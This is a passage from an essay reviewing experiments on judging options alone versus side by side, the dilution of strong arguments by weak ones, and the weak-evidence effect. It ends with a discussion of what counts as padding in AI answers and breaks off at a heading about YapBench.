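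In another of the paper's four studies, each additional piece of mildly favorable information lowered the evaluation further, in a roughly straight line. The averaging formula predicts a curve. If the strong item is worth 90, each weak one is worth 60, and all have equal weight with no initial impression, the rating falls from 90 to 75, then to 70 and 67.5. The first weak item causes half of the largest possible drop, and each later one lowers the rating by less. A steady decline would mean that mediocre publications keep hurting a candidate even when the list is already long. But a test for a linear trend can also detect a curve like this one, so the result is not strong evidence against averaging.

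When the law professors saw two candidates side by side, the same middle-tier publications raised the evaluation.

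## Judging one option alone or two side by side

The law professors' reversal resembles one that Hsee (1998) found with dinnerware in *Less Is Better*. He asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a store where dinnerware sets usually cost $30 to $60, and to name the most they would pay for a set. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken.

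The larger dinnerware set had everything in the smaller one, plus six intact cups, an intact saucer and nine broken pieces. But students who saw only the larger set offered $23.25 on average, while those who saw only the smaller one offered $32.69. Students who saw both offered $32.03 for the larger set and $29.70 for the smaller.

If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the smaller set has a total of 24 and an average of 1, and the larger set has a total of 31 and an average of 0.78. Averaging predicts that the larger set will seem 22 percent worse, and students who saw only one set offered 29 percent less for it. Adding predicts that it will seem 29 percent better, but students who saw both sets offered only 8 percent more for it, perhaps because they saw little value in six more cups with only one saucer.

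Hsee found the same reversal where there were no separate items to average, so averaging is not the whole explanation. He asked 69 students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and another heaped seven ounces into a five-ounce cup. Students who saw one serving offered $1.66 for the eight ounces and $2.26 for the seven. Those who saw both offered $1.85 for the eight and $1.56 for the seven. In a third study, students saw life-size drawings with no weights, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Those who saw only one serving still offered more for the smaller, heaped one.

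Students considered a friend who gave them a $45 scarf more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, after reading that the store's scarves cost $5 to $50 and its coats $50 to $500. The scarf was near the top of its range and the coat near the bottom.

### Why some qualities are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation depends on evaluability, which is how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison. An attribute is hard to evaluate if people don't know its usual value or range, and so can't tell whether a particular amount is good. Few people know whether eight ounces of ice cream is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is not full or that a saucer is broken. Hsee argues that people judging one option rely on what is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. When they see two options, they can compare them, so the attributes that are hard to evaluate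 alone have more influence.

Hsee and colleagues tested part of this with an invented exam. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one exam score. Some knew nothing about how other people did, some knew that the average score was 1,250, and some knew that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

| What the raters knew | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
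|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no information about other scores rated an applicant with the best possible result only 0.7 points higher than one with the worst. Students who knew the average score separated good scores from bad ones but hardly distinguished between scores on the same side of the average. Those who knew the range treated every step between scores as important, and their ratings of the best and worst applicants differed by 5.3 points.

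The same thing happens when options have some attributes that are easy to judge and others that are hard. In an earlier experiment by Hsee, students decided what salary to offer a programmer to work in a special computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language and had mediocre grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with good grades $32,700. Students who saw both offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200.

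Calling an attribute hard to evaluate just because people neglect it when they judge one option would be circular, so Hsee asked the students who had seen one candidate how clear an idea they had of how good each quality was. On a scale from 1 to 4, their answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

A further experiment varied how easy an attribute was to evaluate. In it, 202 students said what they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. Changer A held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 percent, and Changer B held 20 discs with a rating of 0.01 percent. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002 percent to 0.012 percent.

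| What the students knew | A, alone | B, alone | A, side by side | B, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower distortion is better | $212 | $256 | $228 | $204 |
| The range of distortion ratings as well | $222 | $177 | $222 | $186 |

The preference reversal disappeared when students knew the range of sound ratings on the market. Students who saw only Changer B offered $79 less for it when they could tell that its sound rating was close to the worst available. Judging one product alone then led to the same preference as judging both side by side.

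Evaluability may also help explain why people average when they judge a bundle alone. They can often see how good its items are overall, because the good and poor items are both in front of them, but they have more trouble telling whether the bundle contains a lot without another to compare it with. Hsee gives the example of a box of 24 exquisite chocolates and a box with the same chocolates plus 16 low-quality candies. He expects the first box to make a better impression on a customer who sees only one of them.

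### Baseball cards

If evaluability is the cause, people who know what things are worth should be less vulnerable. Hsee predicted that people in the ice cream business would value an eight-ounce serving more than a seven-ounce one even if they saw only one of them. In 2002, the economist John List tested something close to this by selling baseball cards to buyers who included professional dealers. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) describes that experiment and adds a new version.

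The new version took place at a card show in Orlando, Florida, where visitors could bid for ten baseball cards from 1982 or for the same ten cards and three more. A professional grader had rated the three extra cards "poor", the lowest category, but they still raised the set's price-guide value from about $15 to about $18.

The bids were real. The organizer drew one at random, and everyone who had bid more won the cards and paid the amount drawn. A bid affected whether the bidder won but not what they paid, so the best strategy was to bid what the cards were worth to them.

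| Bidders | Ten cards, alone | Thirteen cards, alone | Ten cards, side by side | Thirteen cards, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dealers | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers | $3.52 | $3.36 | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Non-dealers who saw only one set bid less than half as much for thirteen cards as for ten. Those who saw both sets bid 43 cents more for the thirteen. Dealers' bids followed the same pattern, but the differences were small, and the difference between dealers who saw only the ten cards and those who saw only the thirteen was not significant. Fifteen other dealers paid $3 and chose a set, and all of them took the thirteen cards. Alevy and colleagues report that List's original reversal was also weaker among dealers than among other buyers, as Hsee's prediction implies.

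The drop among non-dealers is too large to come from averaging the cards' guide prices. The ten better cards were worth about $1.50 each and the poor ones about $1. Even a bidder who judged the set only by its poor cards would have bid a third less, but bids fell by 55 percent. Some bidders must have thought the poor cards were nearly worthless, or concluded from them that the other ten were not very good either.

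List's original experiment provides some evidence about that second possibility. Its cards were in sealed holders that displayed their grades, so bidders didn't have to guess the quality of the better ones. Non-dealers who saw one set bid $4.85 for the ten cards and $3.06 for the thirteen, a drop of 37 percent. Alevy and colleagues removed the holders and found a larger drop, so guessing about quality may explain part of it. However, the two experiments took place at different times, and other things may have changed. Guessing can't easily explain List's reversal, because bidders could see the grades whether they saw one set or two, yet they valued the thirteen cards more when they saw both.

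### Repeating Hsee's experiments

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies in a preregistered study of 403 people. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. In the first two columns of results, a positive number means that people valued the lesser option more when they saw only one. In the last two, it means that people who saw both valued the greater option more.

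| Study | Alone, 1998 | Alone, 2023 | Side by side, 1998 | Side by side, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | not tested | not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Hsee's surprising finding, that people who see only one option can value the lesser option more highly, held up in all three studies, although the effect for ice cream was less than half its original size. The finding that seems obvious, that people who see both options value the better one more, had weaker support. People who saw both dinnerware sets offered about the same for each, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.23.

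*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk by one of the replicators, suggests that the proposed mechanism may be wrong. If people undervalue the larger set because they can't judge how many intact pieces it has, seeing both sets should show them that it has seven more, and they should then pay more for it.

Perhaps people don't think the larger set is better, because somebody has to throw away its nine broken pieces. That would be a reason to pay less for it, and the low price people offered when they saw it alone would be less of a mistake than it looks. But the broken pieces are just as much trouble when people see both sets, so they can't explain why the large gap in price then disappeared. The ice cream result is better evidence that people value the larger amount more when they see both options, because no one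 has to throw away an extra ounce of ice cream.

### Does the presenter's role matter?

In the original studies of the presenter's paradox, presenters saw both options, while evaluators saw only one. In three experiments, Krüger and colleagues varied people's role separately from the number of options they saw. Whether presenting or evaluating, people preferred the bundle to the single product when they saw both, and were "largely indifferent" when they saw one.

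On this account, customers who saw both versions would choose the bundle, just as presenters do, and presenters who saw only one would care less about the extra. This challenges the explanation that presenters think about pieces and evaluators think about wholes because their tasks differ. Much of the practical problem remains, because someone deciding whether to add an item has to consider the offer with and without it, while the recipient usually sees only the result.

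Krüger and colleagues' results also suggest that a weak extra may neither help nor harm. Alevy and colleagues found something similar in Maryland. They asked some people whether they would contribute $50 or $100 to clean up 500 acres of wetlands, or to clean up the 500 acres and partly clean up another 50. Others got a similar question about preserving farmland. Across the two topics, 62 percent said they would pay for the smaller program and 58 percent for the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people saw both programs, 49 percent chose the larger, 26 percent the smaller, and the rest neither. All the payments were hypothetical.

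Weaver and Garcia found that adding weak items lowered judgments, and not only among law professors. They report that across their four studies, people averaged the items' values when they saw one option and added them when they saw two. Their example is a résumé that lists a job at Goldman Sachs and another at the Railway Credit Union. As weak items were added to a bundle, people's judgments of it fell steadily when they saw it alone and rose steadily when they compared it with another.

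Both research teams agree that people favor the larger bundle when they see two side by side. They disagree about how people judge a bundle alone, perhaps because the extra item gets more weight in some cases than in others. A free song is a small part of buying an iPod, but a middle-tier article is the same sort of thing as a higher-tier one, so a hiring committee has reason to look at it closely.

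Unlike dealers in baseball cards, the law professors showed a clear reversal in their own field. Experience may help more when the items being judged have a market price. Dealers know roughly what three poor cards would sell for, but a middle-tier article has no such price.

### What the judge compares the extra item with

Weaver and Garcia traced the reversal to a shift in reference points, the standards people use to decide whether something is good. Hsee explained the dinnerware result by the same kind of shift. People who see only the larger set compare its 31 intact pieces with the 40 in the box, while people who see both compare the 31 with the other set's 24.

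For the law professors, the shift might work as follows. Suppose a higher-tier article is worth 9 and a middle-tier one 6, on a scale where 0 is neutral. A professor who sees only the candidate with both articles may compare the middle-tier article with the better one, and it falls short by 3. A professor who also sees a candidate with only a higher-tier article has less reason to think about the higher-tier articles, because both candidates have one. That leaves the middle-tier article to compare with nothing, which puts the first candidate ahead by 6.

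The averaging and adding rules also use different reference points. An item's effect depends on its distance from the current rating under averaging and from neutral under adding. A judge who compares the extra item with its absence, instead of with the rest of the bundle, has in effect switched from averaging to adding. This change could explain why a weak but positive item lowers a bundle's rating when people judge the bundle alone and raises it when they see both versions side by side, though it doesn't prove that people calculate averages or sums.

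### Which way of judging is more reliable

Hsee trusts side-by-side comparison if the aim is to find out which option is objectively better, since it reveals differences that people would otherwise overlook. He is less sure about it if the aim is to predict how much somebody will enjoy the result. He imagines a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both and pick one. Even if the critic has the same taste as the public, the chosen version may be less successful than the other would have been, because readers will see only one. People who rate AI answers side by side are in the critic's position, because the person who asked the question often sees only one answer.

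The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither judging one option alone nor comparing two is reliable. People who judge one option may ignore important features because they can't evaluate them. People who compare two may give too much weight to a feature that hardly affects their experience, just because the options differ on it.

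The CD changers are a possible example. Students who saw both offered $24 more for Changer A, which had lower distortion but held 5 discs instead of 20. Few listeners can probably hear the difference between 0.003 and 0.01 percent distortion. If so, those students would have paid extra for an improvement they couldn't hear and given up capacity they would have noticed every day. The students who saw only one changer would have made the better choice, but only because they couldn't tell whether its distortion figure was good.

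Some experiments support Sunstein's concern. In 2004, Hsee and Zhang argued that people overestimate how much a difference will matter to them when they see the options together, an error they called distinction bias. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. People imagined how happy they would be if a book of theirs sold 80, 160 or 240 copies. Those who considered the possibilities together predicted a bigger difference in happiness than those who each considered only one. People did not exaggerate in this way when the scenarios differed in kind rather than amount.

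*Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. In the book experiment, even the people who considered only one possibility were imagining how they would feel, so their answers are only a proxy for how authors feel after actually selling 160 copies.

Unlike the distortion rating, the extra items in a bundle can be useful to the owner. Someone who takes home the larger dinnerware set has six more cups and will use them. In such cases, a side-by-side comparison gives the better answer unless the extras cause some trouble. If the owner will never use an extra, a comparison may make it seem valuable when it is not.

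Some reversals have no obvious right answer. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people judged the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. The unequal settlement pays more and the equal one is fairer, and a person might regret choosing either.

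According to Sunstein, whether to judge options alone or side by side depends on the goal, such as consumer welfare, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. The littering example involves more than one goal. Drivers see one sign, so the students who rated one penalty are the better guide to which wording will discourage littering. A legislator deciding which penalty is actually heavier, and whether it is too heavy for the offense, would do better to compare the two.

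Sunstein also warns that people can be manipulated whether they judge options separately or together. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc in which products better than people's natural reference point looked more attractive when shown separately, while products worse than it looked more attractive when shown together. A store could therefore make its cameras more appealing, without changing them or their prices, by putting its two best on different shelves and its two worst next to each other.

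Under the right conditions, Sunstein prefers what he calls global evaluation to either mode, but he says it is often not feasible. Nobody can read every novel before reviewing one. Telling judges the usual range is easier, and it was enough to remove the reversal for the CD changers. A hiring committee that looks at one candidate could first find out what people at the same stage usually publish. But the range only shows where something stands among its rivals. Students who learned that 0.01 percent was near the worst rating on the market offered much less for that changer, but they still didn't know whether they would hear the difference.

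## Weak arguments added to strong ones

People arguing for something can give only their best reasons or add weaker ones, much as people putting together a bundle choose what to include. Arguments might seem less open to averaging than products, because each one can stand by itself. A mediocre restaurant may make guests wonder about a hotel's spa, but whether smoking makes a car smell has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer.

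### Ten reasons to quit smoking

In *"Top 10" Reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) tested whether adding weaker arguments to strong ones makes a message less persuasive. They took lists of ten reasons that people had published to persuade others and made a shorter version of each with only the strongest reasons. Each participant read one version.

The list of reasons to quit smoking came from the National Institutes of Health and included both a lower risk of a heart attack and better-smelling clothes. The list of reasons to vote came from the election center in Douglas County, Nevada. The reasons to attend the University of Michigan came from an online forum, where the first reason was that the university had no academic weaknesses and the tenth was that students would never run out of coffee houses.

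| List | Readers | What they rated, from 1 to 7 | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking (2 or 10 reasons) | 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 | 3.90 |
| Voting (3 or 10 reasons) | 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Attending Michigan (1 or 10 reasons) | 223 adults online | How convincing the advertisement was | 4.48 | 4.01 |

The shorter list was more persuasive each time, but people who imagined writing the message preferred the longer one. Of 34 people who imagined running a campaign against smoking, 30 chose the list of ten. More than four-fifths of 51 Michigan students also chose all ten reasons to attend their university.

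As in the original studies of the presenter's paradox, the differences between readers are only narrowly significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. The short lists also had both fewer and better reasons than the long ones. Without a list of ten strong reasons for comparison, the experiments can't show that weak reasons, rather than length, caused the harm.

Averaging predicts a smaller drop than the one in the smoking result. The staff who took that survey also rated how serious each reason was. The two strongest reasons averaged 6.61 and the other eight averaged 5.79. The average of all ten is therefore 5.95, a predicted drop of about 0.7 points. The smokers' ratings of how severe the consequences were fell by 1.6 points, from 6.39 to 4.80, ending below the average for even the eight weaker reasons. Because there were so few smokers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop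 runs from about 0.3 to 2.9 points, so chance may have exaggerated it.

Weaver, Hock and Garcia also tested lists of reasons to exercise on 54 students who wanted to be fit. They expected the weaker reasons to matter most to students with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard and so might read the arguments more closely. Those students were more likely to say they would exercise after reading three reasons (4.99) than after reading ten (3.66). Students with a low need for cognition were slightly more likely to say so after reading ten (4.62) than after reading three (4.21), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

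This resembles an older finding by Petty and Cacioppo, who in 1984 gave students either three strong arguments for a new exam or nine specious ones. One specious argument compared exempting undergraduates from the exam to racial discrimination. Students who thought the exam would begin the next year found the three strong arguments more persuasive. Those who thought it was ten years away found the nine specious ones more persuasive, apparently because they judged by the number of arguments.

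Someone who hears a specious argument, such as a foolish comparison, may decide that the speaker is unreliable and doubt the good arguments too. But a weak argument that is true, such as that quitting smoking makes clothes smell better, should not make anyone trust a health agency less.

### Side effects

Adding weak reasons to strong ones makes an argument less persuasive. When the strong items are warnings, adding weak ones can leave the reader less worried than the facts justify. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, studied this in American drug advertisements, which have to mention frequent side effects as well as severe ones, so a commercial may mention dry mouth soon after thoughts of suicide.

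In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the depression drug Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out the mentions of nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the shorter version rated the side effects as more severe. The researchers then repeated the comparison with printed information about other drugs.

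| Drug | People | Severity, major side effects only | Severity, major and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page table of facts | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

Across these experiments and one more, with 2,855 people in total, the minor side effects lowered the ratings by 0.285 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). The effect is small, but the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence from the studies of reasons, because the samples are large and the results are consistent.

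Even a small weight on the minor side effects could explain the drop. Suppose people rate headache and dry mouth, the two minor side effects of Xylopinol, at 2 on the seven-point scale. Under the averaging rule, the two together would need only about 9 percent of the total weight to lower the rating from 5.85 to 5.52.

The effect does not depend on how people understood the question about severity, which they may have taken to ask for an average, as with the sets of furniture. Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about the overall risk of using the drugs described in print, which an added headache cannot reduce, and those ratings fell too, from 5.60 to 5.29 for Xylopinol. People who read the full list for Concerta also thought it safer to take than people who read the shorter list did (3.47 against 3.14).

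Inattention doesn't explain the effect either, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the major side effects than those who heard the shorter one (3.18 against 2.78). They may instead have inferred from the mention of something as minor as dry mouth that the company was listing everything that ever happened to a patient, and that the worst effects were very rare.

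The researchers also claim that the longer lists make drugs more attractive, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, people who saw the full list did not find the drug significantly more attractive. The claim rests on an indirect effect. The full list lowered people's ratings of severity, and people who gave lower ratings tended to like the drug more. That second link is a correlation, and people who trust medicines in general might both give lower severity ratings and like the drug more.

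One remedy that worked was to print the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black type. The severity rating for the Xylopinol advertisement was then 5.84, almost the same as when the advertisement left out the minor ones. This fits the averaging formula if the red type gave the major effects more weight. But red type may also be alarming in itself, and no group saw the major side effects alone in red.

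### Looking only for confirmation

Minor side effects are relevant to a drug's safety, but irrelevant facts can also dilute a judgment. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that participants gave a product less credit after reading facts they knew were irrelevant. In their account, shoppers who want a particular benefit look for signs that a product will provide it. These shoppers sort each fact as confirming or not confirming the benefit, so they group irrelevant facts with unfavorable ones.

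Suppose a shopper wants a toothpaste that prevents cavities and reads that one brand contains fluoride and comes in a tube that stands upright. The fluoride confirms that the toothpaste will work. The shopper then asks whether the tube suggests that the toothpaste prevents cavities, decides that it doesn't, and becomes a little less confident. The shopper should also have asked whether the tube suggests that the toothpaste does *not* prevent cavities. It doesn't, so the tube should not change the shopper's confidence.

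Averaging also predicts that the upright tube will make a promising toothpaste seem slightly worse. But if the shopper thought the toothpaste was probably useless, averaging predicts that the tube will make it seem slightly better. The one-sided search predicts that the tube will make even this toothpaste seem worse, as long as the shopper is still asking whether it works. The one-sided search can explain why people predict better grades for a lazy student after reading irrelevant details about him, but only if they are asking whether he will get poor grades.

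Meyvis and Janiszewski found that dilution depended on whether people had the desired benefit in mind as they took in the information. This supports their account, because people who are not yet looking for anything have no reason to classify the tube as "not confirming". If people simply averaged all they knew about a product, their purpose in reading should matter less. The account also fits the Chinese-language experiment, in which only the instruction to consider the opposite conclusion eliminated dilution, since it makes people ask whether the information counts against a conclusion as well as whether it supports it.

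However, irrelevant facts do not always hurt a product. Manoel (2010), in a master's thesis on dilution, describes a shampoo advertised with the slogan "We put silk in a bottle", although the company's spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. Shoppers who can't tell whether a feature matters may assume that it helps. Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart, in *Positively useless*, found that adding an irrelevant review to positive ones made people like a product more, but only if the irrelevant review carried a bad rating, such as one star. Neither averaging nor a one-sided search predicts this increase in liking. Readers who saw the badly rated review felt more confident that they had the whole story.

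### When a weak reason is worse than none

A weak reason can lower belief even when no strong one comes before it. The psychologists Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman called this the weak-evidence effect in 2011. In one of their experiments, people judged how likely a public policy was to have a certain result, such as wider use of hybrid and electric cars. Those who read one weak reason to expect the result thought it less likely than those who read no reason, although other people judged that the same reason supported it.

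The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Medical Xpress (2011) describes experiments in which participants could take $10 for certain or receive $30 if a prediction came true. Betting had the higher expected payoff if the chance was better than one in three. The predictions included milk in a refrigerator spoiling by a certain date and Republicans winning the House of Representatives in 2010. According to The Phoenix's *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, people who learned that a Republican in a close race had received an endorsement were less likely to bet on the party.

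The researchers think that people given a weak reason concentrate on it and neglect other causes, while people given no reason think of their own, which are probably more convincing. "People take what you suggest and run with it", Fernbach told Brown University (2011). On this account, lowering the estimate of Republicans' chances is a mistake, because the other ways for them to win remain possible.

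Lowering a judgment after hearing a weak argument can be correct if the person who made it would have given a better one if they had it. A prosecutor whose whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence has presumably looked for more evidence and not found it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this idea with a game about five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who could see all five showed one to a judge, who then estimated whether the five averaged more or less than five inches. The judge knew that one contestant earned a reward for a verdict of "longer" and the other for a verdict of "shorter".

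Suppose every whole number of inches is equally likely, and the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the stick is weak evidence for "longer", and the expected average is 5.2 inches. But if the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches, and the expected average falls to about 3.8.

Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they thought each contestant would show from a sample set. About two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, those people gave an average judgment of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The others averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations but did not manipulate them, so how carefully people thought about the game may have affected both their expectations and their judgments. Still,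 the inference explains why the same stick pushed one group toward the opposite conclusion and left the other undecided.

This does not rule out Fernbach's explanation, and both processes may occur. The inference about a motivated speaker explains the example of the 30-minute power cut less easily, because no one in it is trying to persuade anyone that the milk will spoil.

### Faint praise

A letter of recommendation can prompt the same inference. If a mathematics teacher recommends James for a university course in mathematics and writes only that he is polite and punctual, the reader will probably think less of James. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, argue that the missing evidence lowers the reader's opinion, not the praise itself.

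Let h be the hypothesis that James is good at mathematics and n the event that the teacher does not mention his ability. Bayes' rule gives

P(h | n) = P(n | h) × P(h) / P(n)

Belief falls whenever P(n | h) is smaller than P(n | not h), in other words when silence is less likely about a good student than about a poor one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts out 60 percent sure that James is good. If he is good, the teacher would say so 80 percent of the time and say nothing 20 percent of the time. If he is not, the teacher would praise his mathematics anyway 10 percent of the time, criticize it 20 percent of the time and say nothing 70 percent of the time. Then

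P(h | n) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

The silence lowers the reader's belief that James is a good student from 60 to 30 percent. Praise for his punctuality may still help him slightly. If good students are 1.2 times as likely as poor ones to be punctual, the odds rise from 3/7 to about 0.51, or a probability of 34 percent, still well below the original 60.

The conclusion depends on who is writing. A personal tutor who sees James once a term might not mention his mathematics 90 percent of the time, whether or not he is good at it. The reader would then learn nothing from the omission, and the belief would stay at 60 percent before they considered his punctuality.

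The same researchers tested these predictions in an earlier paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). In Cardiff, 95 students rated whether James should get a place to study mathematics, read one or two statements from a referee, and rated him again after each. The weak statement, that he was punctual and tried to look smart, lowered the ratings when it came from his mathematics teacher but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who rarely saw him. The difference between the two referees was significant only in a one-sided test.

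The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if he was good at mathematics, and how likely if he was not. Of the 62 who had read only the weak statement, 58 gave answers implying that the referee's silence about his ability was a bad sign. As the theory predicts, the other four did not lower their ratings. But many of the 58 had read the tutor's letter, which had no reliable effect, so the estimates are a poor guide to who would lower their rating.

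### After a strong argument

The faint-praise argument does not justify a lower rating when a weak argument follows a strong one. If the teacher has already written that James is excellent at mathematics, the letter no longer omits his ability. In the example, the teacher is eight times as likely to write this about a good student, so it raises the odds that James is good from 1.5 to 12, a probability of about 92 percent. Adding that he is punctual multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the probability to about 93.5 percent.

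Some of the Cardiff students read that James was sharp, clever and quick to learn before they read that he was punctual. Their average rating after the strong statement was 77.5 out of 100, and the weak statement then raised it. Averaging predicts the opposite, because a weak argument should lower a rating more when that rating is already high. Harris and colleagues count this as evidence against averaging.

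The Cardiff result also seems to conflict with the studies of "Top 10" lists, but the students in Cardiff rated James both before and after the weak statement, so they could compare him with and without it, much as people do in joint evaluation. Readers of the lists rated the whole message once. This can't be the only reason for the difference, because people in Shanteau's bead experiment also revised their estimates step by step, and their estimates fell. But the extra beads favored neither box, while punctuality is plainly a good quality. The decision researcher Lola Lopes suggested in 1985 that people average less when each item clearly counts for or against a conclusion.

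A weak argument after a strong one can suggest that there are no other strong ones. Someone who reads one excellent reason to attend a university may imagine that there are more, and might reasonably become less enthusiastic if the advertisement goes on to mention coffee houses. This may be part of why the ten reasons to attend Michigan were less convincing than the first one alone. It is less likely to explain the result for the smokers, who had smoked for 22 years on average and probably knew the main reasons to quit before they saw either list.

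## What counts as padding in an AI answer

Researchers chose the weak items in the experiments on bundles and arguments, so they knew which ones were weak. The sentences in an AI answer aren't labeled as weak or strong, so anyone who wants to study or reduce padding first has to identify it.

A sentence in an AI answer is padding if the person who asked would be at least as well off without it, taking into account the time it takes to read. If reading time didn't count, almost nothing would be padding, because nearly any true sentence is worth a little to somebody. The assistant usually knows little about the person, so in practice the test applies to the kinds of people who would plausibly send that message.

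If an answer gives the same instruction twice, a reader could lose either sentence without harm, but not both. The test therefore works only if one rechecks what is left after each cut.

### Four hard cases

Suppose someone asks how to clean a shower with bleach, and the answer includes "Don't mix bleach with vinegar, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas." The warning takes about three seconds to read, or 50 minutes in total for a thousand readers, which is worth it if it stops even one of them from mixing the two. "Always be careful when cleaning" is quicker to read, but it probably wouldn't change what anyone does.

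Background that a novice needs can be padding for an expert. Programmers use a tool called Git to save versions of their files, and each saved version is called a commit. An experienced programmer who asks how to undo the last commit needs only the command. A novice also needs to know whether the command will delete the work in that commit, since some ways of undoing it do. An explanation of what Git is would be padding for both.

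A second example is useful if it rules out a mistake that the first one allows. In the programming language Python, round(2.5) gives 2, which suggests that Python rounds halves down. But round(3.5) gives 4, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. A third example, that round(4.5) gives 4, adds little.

A hedge is useful if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. An assistant that writes "I'm not sure about this" only when it is likely to be wrong gives the reader a reason to check. If it ends every answer with "I can make mistakes," the sentence doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is right, just as a white bead and a red bead together didn't change the odds in Shanteau's experiment.

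### Kinds of padding

Suppose someone asks whether to back up a laptop before updating it. A good answer is "Yes, because a failed update could wipe your files." An assistant could pad it in several ways:

| Kind of padding | Example | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and restated questions | "You're asking whether to back up your laptop before an update." | None, only a reading cost |
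| Generic caveats and closing offers | "Every computer is different. Let me know if you have other questions!" | None, mostly a reading cost |
| True but irrelevant facts | "The first laptops went on sale in the early 1980s." | Dilution effect |
| Weak extra reasons or options | "It's also a good chance to tidy your folders." | Presenter's paradox |

Restating the question gives the reader nothing new to average in, so it should take up time without lowering their judgment of the answer. The same is usually true of a generic caveat, although "every computer is different" might make a nervous reader wonder whether the advice applies to theirs.

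The date of the first laptops, like Robert's tennis, is irrelevant to the question. But it is so plainly irrelevant that few readers would become less convinced that they need a backup. A fact that sounds as if it might matter, such as the usual length of an update, seems more likely to dilute the advice. Tidy folders are a real but minor benefit, like better-smelling clothes for someone who quits smoking.

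The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of AI answers, give raters one box to tick for irrelevant information and another for repetition. There is no box for relevant but weak reasons, which are harder to spot because they are on topic.

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) uses a slightly different definition, under which a response is verbose if a shorter one could keep the same meaning. This covers repetition and long-winded phrasing but not irrelevant facts, because those are part of the answer's meaning.

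The researchers inspected verbose responses that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types: repeating the question or adding unrelated information, being vague, listing several answers, adding detail, and adding formatting. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit," when the answer was bunny costumes. Listing several answers like this is worse than adding weak options to a strong one, because the reader can't tell which option is right. A vague response isn't padding, because cutting it leaves nothing. An example would be a model that is asked for the size of a dataset and writes only "It is very large."

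### Measuring the excess in YapBench

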